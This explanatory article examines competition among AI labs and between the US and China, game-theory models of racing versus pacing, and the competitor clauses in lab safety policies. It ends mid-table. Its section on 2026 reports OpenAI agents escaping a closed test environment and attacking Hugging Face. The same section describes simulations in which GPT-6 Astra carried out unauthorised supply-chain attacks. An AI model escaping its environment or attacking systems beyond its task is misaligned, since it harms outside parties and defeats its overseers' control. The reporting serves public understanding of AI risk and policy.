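# How Rivalry Between States and Companies Affects AI Safety, and the Options for Slowing Down Together

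## Who is competing over advanced AI, and why do governments call it a security matter?

Advanced AI comes from a small number of companies, nearly all in the United States and China. They train general-purpose models that can write software, do parts of scientific research and operate a computer for hours on their own. Companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time are called *frontier labs*. They compete with one another for customers and investors, while the American and Chinese governments compete for the economic and military advantages they expect from the technology. Companies and officials often say that a rival's progress limits how much they can spend on safety or how far they can slow down. In September 2026, the heads of several American labs nevertheless called for a slower pace. Since then, the debate has been over whether competitors can slow down together,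 and whether any of them could do so alone without giving up too much.

### The companies and the two governments

Four American companies lead the field, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September 2026 interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI (which he founded). Meta, the owner of Facebook, also trains large models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that only a few months usually separate the American labs and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

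The main Chinese developers fund their work in different ways. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are conglomerates with plenty of other income. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says they probably also have large stockpiles of American chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are much smaller and unprofitable, so they have to keep releasing new models to raise the money they need to operate. These start-ups therefore have commercial reasons to hurry, regardless of what Beijing wants.

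A *lead* is how far one developer or country is ahead of another, usually measured in months of progress. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* would add roughly two months to that figure, because Epoch dates models by their public release and American labs often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them. The two months are a personal estimate, but the size of a lead does depend on which event is used to date each model.

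Much of the American lead rests on *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train and run their models. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese labs. The United States protects this advantage with *export controls*, legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or related services to another country. The controls do not fully cut off China's access. According to figures from the same institute reported by Mint, Chinese firms rent nearly a quarter of China's compute from data centres abroad, and smuggled chips supply another fifth.

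Chinese developers also gain from following close behind. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. In practice, this means sending huge numbers of questions to a rival's product. ChinaTalk mentions one campaign of 151 million exchanges, which it attributes to Alibaba. A follower can also read the leader's published research, or wait until specialised training data that was expensive last year becomes cheap. People arguing about distillation often fail to distinguish it from these other methods, though a ban on copying would stop only distillation.

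President Trump has refused to slow American AI development, arguing that China would catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, as quoted in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. His administration now uses the term *super intelligence*, or SI, for advanced AI in its official texts. Congress may take a different approach. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

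China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in Global Times, cites Chinese experts who say both American camps want to contain China. Global Times is a state newspaper and has an interest in that reading, but the reading has some merit, since Amodei himself wants the United States to keep its lead and its chip controls while it slows down.

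### Three contests that share the name "AI race"

The first contest is between companies, and a frontier lab's nearest rival is usually another American lab. Martin compares the position of Anthropic and OpenAI to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would do better if both held back but neither dares to hold back alone. When he gave the interview, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and public shareholders give a company another reason not to fall behind. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

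Countries compete over something broader and harder to measure. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American debate mixes the capability of the best models with other things, including talent, electricity, data and the number of people who use Chinese models. Chip supply is a much better guide than total electricity to whether the United States can safely slow development of its best models. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and commentators offer this as evidence that it will win. But industry uses almost two thirds of Chinese power, and no amount of power makes up for a lack of advanced chips.

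Armed forces also compete to put AI to use in war. In September, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Restraint in this contest does not necessarily slow the other two contests. Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

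Bessent's separation is only partial. In the same interview, he called the lead of the private American labs the country's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If that is right, a product launch by one of these labs also contributes to national defence, and an official who takes this view will count any delay to the launch as a loss of security.

A remedy for one kind of competition may not affect another. A rule that slowed every American lab equally would remove much of the pressure between those companies but none of the pressure from China. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons would reduce neither pressure.

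### What governments hope to gain, and what they fear

Officials hope to get some of the same benefits from AI as any large organisation. A model that can read and compare more documents than a staff of analysts is useful to an intelligence agency, and one that can work through many versions of a plan is useful to a general. Governments also have an economic interest in AI. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could reach 2.5 per cent of US economic output next year, so a slowdown in the industry would show in the national accounts. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" rules, but not ones that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

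Breaking into computer networks is the AI capability with the best public measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a series of simulated company networks and tests whether models can take them over. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Before April 2026, no model had completed it. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

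That network was small and weakly defended. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that AISI therefore spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

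Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the result's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network, which was smaller and simpler than those of most real organisations. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but he still told British organisations to reassess their defences.

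The low price will matter more to a security service than the capability itself, because states already employ people who can break into company networks. Those people are scarce, which limits how many attacks a state can attempt, and AI that costs $168 a run begins to ease that limit.

The speed of change also explains why officials care about a lead of a few months. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead could complete tasks nearly three times as long. This is a rough estimate from a narrow set of tests, and AISI warns that the trend is not guaranteed to hold. The models of that spring had already exceeded it.

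The fears follow from the same facts, since a tool that helps one country's agencies would also help a rival's. Although Amodei wants to slow down, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Criminals and terrorists might also misuse the tool. Martin cites an Anthropic report that users in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for research that could help make biological weapons. Governments also fear loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it and its developers cannot correct or stop it. This fear extends beyond American labs. In November Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", in the words of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

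### Why slowing down became a mainstream question in 2026

Two developments in 2026 drew attention to the question beyond specialists. AI systems did a growing share of the work of building their successors, and during developers' tests, AI agents (systems that act on their own through a computer) reached outside systems without authorisation.

The end point of the first development is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same, with little or no human involvement. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that this was "starting to happen" across the industry. He meant a partial form, in which people still direct the work. In November he said that no current model could build its successor without human involvement, but that one might be able to before long. Some people fear that AI would then improve too quickly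 for anyone to examine each new model before it helped to make the next.

In the best-known incident, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped their closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that had no part in their task. The economic damage was small, but Amodei took the incident as a warning because a more capable group with the same disposition could have done far more harm, and because milder cases had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. AISI later looked for the same tendency in simulations, where no real system was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the new model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Frudd quotes Bessent's claim in November that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models,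 which is hard to reconcile with these attacks by OpenAI's models.

Slowing down is not necessarily the remedy. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, co-founder of a company that sells AI security, told TechRadar that the July agents had run for days in an unmonitored system, and that the victim noticed before the people in charge of the agents did. On his view, the urgent need is to supervise existing models better. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the criticism is still valid. Supporters of a slowdown would reply that labs need time to build such supervision.

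Most of those supporters ask for *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced models grow, without stopping development. A *pause* is a temporary halt to an activity such as training, testing or release, and the term is unclear unless the activity is named. Martin attributes the preference for pacing to a fatalistic belief in the industry that anything people can invent will eventually be invented, so an indefinite pause would not last. ChinaTalk does not count delaying a release as pacing, since a lab can keep improving an unreleased model and its successors internally.

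A *safety cost* is anything a developer gives up to reduce risk, such as time, money, compute or performance. For example, Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the model's security and behaviour, while continuing smaller research projects. No rival had promised to match the delay, so this was a small *unilateral slowdown*.

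The main events from July to early December 2026, in order:

- July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during an evaluation.
- 12 September: Amodei calls for pacing; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voice support.
- 25 September: the United States announces an AI dialogue and an incident hotline with China.
- 29 September: Trump and six technology companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
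- 16 November: the US Commerce Department further restricts China's access to advanced chips, including chips for rent abroad.
- 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss military AI.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes his second essay on pacing and discloses Anthropic's training delay.
- 1 December: AISI publishes the Zero Energy results.

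## Why would a rival make a developer accept more risk?

A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers, investment or military advantage to a competitor close behind. If a less careful competitor then finishes first, the developer has lost these benefits without making anyone much safer. Economists and political scientists have modeled this pressure formally and found that it ranges from weak to strong depending on the conditions, and that competitors sometimes restrain themselves.

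### Two games that need different remedies

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its simplest model of an AI race, two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The table ranks the outcomes for each developer from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| What they do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
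| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B slows down | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A slows down, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. In the stag hunt, A prefers to slow down if B does, and races only if it expects B to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, because neither developer can gain by changing course alone.

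Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, because each developer wants to slow down if the other does and only needs good reason to believe that it will. Reassurance isn't enough in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow down. The payoffs have to change, for example through a legal penalty or the prospect that the rival will retaliate later.

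The game two countries are in depends largely on how bad they think a catastrophe would be compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that can either pause or race towards AI far more capable than humans. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be larger than 1.

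A simplified version of their set-up shows when the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. It has two equally capable states, leaves out luck, and gives the loser nothing. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first but has a 15% chance of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. This is more than 0.5 when C is below about 2.3, which puts the states in a prisoner's dilemma. Above that, they are in a stag hunt. If the loser still gets 0.3 because some of the benefits spread, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

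For anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction, 2.3 is a low threshold. But the result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. With a 1 per cent risk, and again nothing for the loser, C would have to exceed 49. People who disagree about whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be disagreeing about how likely a loss of control is, rather than about the strategy.

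In the full model, Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which each state pauses whatever the other does, and conditions in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the two are almost level. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, which would move states towards restraint, citing open letters and opinion polls. Those sources record the views of researchers and the public, which governments may not share. Some of the team work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing such AI.

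*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that a prisoner's dilemma describes what supporters of racing believe, but disputes those beliefs. It argues that supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If the situation is instead a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, a country that races because it expects its rival to race can cause the rival to do so.

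### How a lead pays for safety

Developers can also choose something between racing and pausing. The best-known model of that choice is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team for which capability minus s is highest builds its system first. That system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

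A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care which of them wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know the other's capability. The lead is the difference between their capabilities, measured on the same scale as safety rather than in months. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it.

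- If the follower stays behind, the leader wins with safety s, and the follower can expect s × (1 − e).
- To overtake, the follower has to make up the lead by taking less care. Its safety must fall just below s − lead, which is also roughly the payoff it can expect from winning.
- Staying behind is at least as good for the follower when s × (1 − e) ≥ s − lead. This simplifies to s ≤ lead ÷ e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of lead ÷ e, or 1 if the lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. With the same lead and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could then overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as if it stayed behind (0.4 × 0.5).

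Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it as a special case of a more general model. Because the formula divides the lead by enmity, halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, until the leader is fully safe. If the teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions.

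To see how the number of teams and their knowledge of one another affect the risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and an upper limit. A high limit means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. With a limit of 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
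| Nobody's, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk here because they make it more likely that the best two are close together. Knowledge of capabilities raises it because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether cutting corners would help. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and they are unlikely to win. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

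The 2013 paper recommends building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, also finds that having more developers adds danger, because splitting an industry among more of them shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. But a merger concentrates control of the technology in fewer hands, a drawback that the 2013 model leaves out.

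### What luck changes

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, so in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model a higher score raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. How much a higher score helps depends on what they call decisiveness. A team that scores 0.2 above its rival wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6 and 98 per cent when it is 20.

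Developers are less tempted to cut corners when a small advantage does little to decide the winner, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also changes whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this knowledge makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Openness mostly shows weaker teams that they are too far behind to catch up, so they stop cutting corners. The danger from close rivals outweighs this benefit only in a highly decisive race.

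Races will probably become more decisive as the technology nears completion and researchers understand which steps remain. If so, disclosure that reduces risk-taking early in a race could increase it near the end. A false belief that the end is near could also do harm, because developers act on how decisive they think the race is.

In another version of the model, any team's tests can cause a disaster, not just the winner's. Every team then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it from a smaller share of the total risk. This version is closer to AI development, where several labs train and release powerful models at the same time.

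### The laggard that gambles

A larger lead does not always make a race safer when competitors can wait and learn, contrary to what the 2013 formula suggests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, describes two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time, partly by chance. At each stage, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. If it knows enough, it can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better and is less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

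A state that is behind can compete only by deploying an AI system it barely understands. It will do so if it badly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of success. If it catches up, it can get the same performance with less risk, and it becomes more careful. A close race between hostile and capable rivals can therefore be safer than one with a clear leader. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one has little chance of success, the weaker one stays out of the race, and the danger rises as it catches up.

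A country that widens its lead over a hostile rival might therefore cause the rival to give up or to take more risk, depending on how capable the rival remains. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide which side to help or hinder. In their model, reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous, so they think it may be the better course.

Safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version of the technology at every stage if the risk of disaster from each attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, only the leading state does. Above 20 per cent, neither does. An advance that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would then deploy their most powerful versions. An advance that made the technology almost harmless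 would still help. These thresholds depend on the numbers chosen, but the effect is familiar, as people often offset part of a safety improvement by taking more risk.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competitors who fall behind are dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants who fell behind turned to unsafe development. The results did not support the preregistered prediction about the difference between higher and lower levels of risk, and participants' general attitude to risk did not explain their choices.

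*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a two-player race from the same researchers and lists what a company earns in each round. Safe development earns 1.0 if the rival is also safe and 0.6 if it is not, while unsafe development earns 2.4 and 2.0 in the same two cases. Unsafe development therefore earns more in every round, whatever the rival does, and two unsafe companies earn twice as much as two safe ones. The only reason for care is a private risk that builds up with each unsafe choice. This may be a fair picture of a company that earns money now and faces the danger later, but it makes restraint harder than in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where two players who cooperate earn more straight away than two who don't.

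### When profit alone is enough for restraint

A lab can change its pace many times and see how its rival responds. After Amodei's September call for pacing, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled this interaction in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between zero and a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below that maximum. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm passes the level that safety research can handle, and it tends to grow as that firm moves further past that level. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

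For two level firms that have just reached this limit, there is a simple test of whether they would earn more by keeping pace with safety together than by racing together. Let *growth* be the rate at which each firm's profits rise when both go flat out, and let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Pacing together pays if

risk of disaster per year > (1 − g) × growth.

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing down. If profits would grow by 6 per cent a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the firms prefer to slow down only if the risk exceeds 3 per cent a year. Two firms facing a constant risk of 2.5 per cent a year would both prefer to race, even though they would face a 22 per cent chance of disaster within ten years.

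In that example, the firms earn more when both race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma and neither would want an agreement to stop. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only through their lost profits. A level of danger that suits two companies may be far too high for everyone else, and only the public or its government has a reason to object.

At higher risks, self-interest starts to favour restraint. The paper finds a middle range of risk in which either racing or pacing can last, much as in a stag hunt, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. At still higher risks, only pacing can last. A leading firm then goes only as far beyond the safety limit as it finds worthwhile, and stops until safety research or its rival catches up. It can let the rival catch up because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. Faster safety research makes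 pacing easier to sustain, but cannot by itself rule out a race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When firms choose their level of safety repeatedly, knowing how close a rival is lets each of them slow down on condition that the other does. The same knowledge was dangerous in the 2013 model because teams chose their level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival was close could tempt them to cut corners.

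AI development today looks more like the repeated game, since labs release models every few months and watch one another closely. It could become more like a single contest if recursive self-improvement made the next few months decisive. A lab that expects such a contest has less reason to care how its rivals will respond later, so cooperation would be easiest to establish before anyone believes the decisive months have begun.

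### Buying a rival out with knowledge

A leader might also give the laggard a reason to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states whose research brings immediate benefits and might at some point produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives its owner a lasting advantage. The research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states.

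Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the laggard keeps learning while the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and both race. The leader can pursue the breakthrough without competition, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it. Both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

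Paying the laggard to stay out of the race sometimes works too. But if the leader offers only money, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. Stafford and Trager find that in some cases the deal can last even if one side cannot observe whether the other is keeping it.

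Whether both sides accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. In one example, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a gap of three or more, the leader sees too little threat from the laggard to make a deal worthwhile. Higher stakes can make a deal easier, because the leader has more to fear from a race. But if each ordinary discovery is valuable enough, there is no gap at which both sides will accept.

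The paper compares the arrangement to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI version would be harder to accept in at least one respect, because the laggard would have to let its rival reach the decisive breakthrough first, and until then only the rival's interest in continuing the deal would protect it. Distillation also weakens the leader's offer, because a laggard that can already copy much of the leader's ability has less reason to give up research in exchange for it.

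### How well the assumptions fit AI

These models differ in their details, but most of the danger in them comes from a valuable prize for finishing first. A developer with less to lose by coming second has less reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a new fighter jet. Even bitter rivals would be unlikely to risk a catastrophe to build one first, because coming second would change little.

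Commercial AI has not been a winner-takes-all contest so far. Several labs sell competing models, and followers catch up within months. The prize could become decisive later if recursive self-improvement turned a lead of months into one that nobody could close. This is a serious possibility, but a developer that treats it as certain will accept more risk than the evidence supports. Enmity also depends on the rival. An American lab may dislike losing to another American lab, but one that shares Amodei's view of authoritarian states will dislike losing to a Chinese lab far more. Under the 2013 formula, a developer with the same lead would choose less safety when its rival is Chinese than when its rival is American.

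It is also doubtful that a disaster short of human extinction would harm everyone equally. In July's attack by OpenAI's agents, the immediate victim was Hugging Face, not OpenAI. A developer has less reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders, whether or not it has a rival. If the damage falls mainly on the developer that caused it, its rivals have one less reason to rush because, as Stafford and colleagues point out, they don't need to win early just to stop a reckless competitor from deploying first. Their main results still hold in that case, because each side still wants to win.

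Some competitors may also fear a disaster less than others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies might be less concerned about casualties than democracies, but their evidence comes from conventional wars, so it is a weak guide to Chinese or American AI policy. They derive the consequence that a cautious developer takes more risk against a careless rival than against another cautious one, whichever country is careless.

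*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* splits the incentive to race into three parts. A developer may hurry because it values early benefits over later ones, because others bear part of the danger, or because a rival might take the prize. Agreements with rivals deal mainly with the third reason. A monopolist with impatient investors would still have the first reason to hurry.

The most hopeful reply is to the assumption that safety slows a developer down. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, courts and regulators all give companies some reason to make AI safe, although competition can weaken those incentives. Amodei goes further and describes what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts responsible practices and market pressure leads others to copy them.

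His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the Armstrong model's terms, a safety measure that attracts staff or buyers adds to a company's score, and the company can adopt it without letting its rivals get ahead.

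Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company, and he offers no figures, but the mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. He does not claim that it is enough. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose progress also speeds up everyone else.

The mechanism also depends on outsiders noticing and valuing what a company does, so it works better for published research or a reliable product than for precautions that outsiders can't see. It works least well for pacing, because a lab that delays a stronger model has nothing new to sell during the delay, and its customers can buy a rival's model instead. In the same essay, Amodei asks for legislation to control the pace of AI, which would be largely unnecessary if market pressure could do it.

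## What safety costs have the labs accepted, and which have they refused?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy describing the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. All three have kept the option of taking fewer precautions if their competitors do. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta paused or delayed some of their work for safety reasons, but none stopped developing stronger models.

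### Rivals in the labs' safety policies

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how much they could help someone cause a catastrophe. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, uses biological weapons as the example. An ASL-2 model might offer instructions for making one, but they would be unreliable and no more detailed than internet search results. An ASL-3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge. If Anthropic could not immediately protect such a model properly, it had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

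The policy faced a small test in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful. The delay was short, but he ordered the tests without knowing the result, and a worse result would have meant a much longer delay.

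Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. According to theaimonitor's *The Voluntary Brake*, Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. The new version dropped that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that some of the old commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. One is that a developer whose model reaches certain levels of capability should have a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations, but it does not promise to follow them if its rivals do not. It still makes some commitments regardless of what its rivals do, including at least ASL-3 protections for models that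 could help with chemical or biological weapons.

The new policy has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has "a significant lead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the same condition in February. The appendix remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

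This condition makes the commitment weakest in a close race, which is also where the danger is greatest in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. Since Amodei thinks only a few months usually separate the American labs, the company may rarely have such a lead.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that restraint by one company can backfire, because if a careful developer pauses and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This is a strong argument against a long pause that lets a reckless rival take over the market, but a much weaker one against a short pause or a precaution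 that requires money rather than time.

In an online discussion of the new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the change from an unconditional to a conditional commitment "massive", and said that Anthropic could have written the condition into the old text if it had always intended one. The change also matters to other labs if they are in a stag hunt with Anthropic. The old pledge gave them some reassurance, at least on paper, that Anthropic would hold back, but the new one depends on Anthropic's private view of the race.

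OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to revise its rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), so this clause may not last.

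The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is that a dangerous model does less additional harm if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. That is reasonable for misuse but does not work well for loss of control, because a second system that its developer cannot control adds to the danger from the first.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. DeepMind regards some precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if other developers adopt them too, and its own adoption may depend on whether they do. OpenAI's clause is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, since it requires a release that everyone can see and a public announcement. Anthropic's clause depends on whether it has a significant lead, and the company can conclude that it has lost one without anyone outside agreeing.

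### The slowdowns of 2026

The table lists the slowdowns of 2026 and the reasons the companies gave for them. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

| Company and date | What stopped, and for how long | Stated reason | What continued |
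|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning for its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | July's attack on Hugging Face | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
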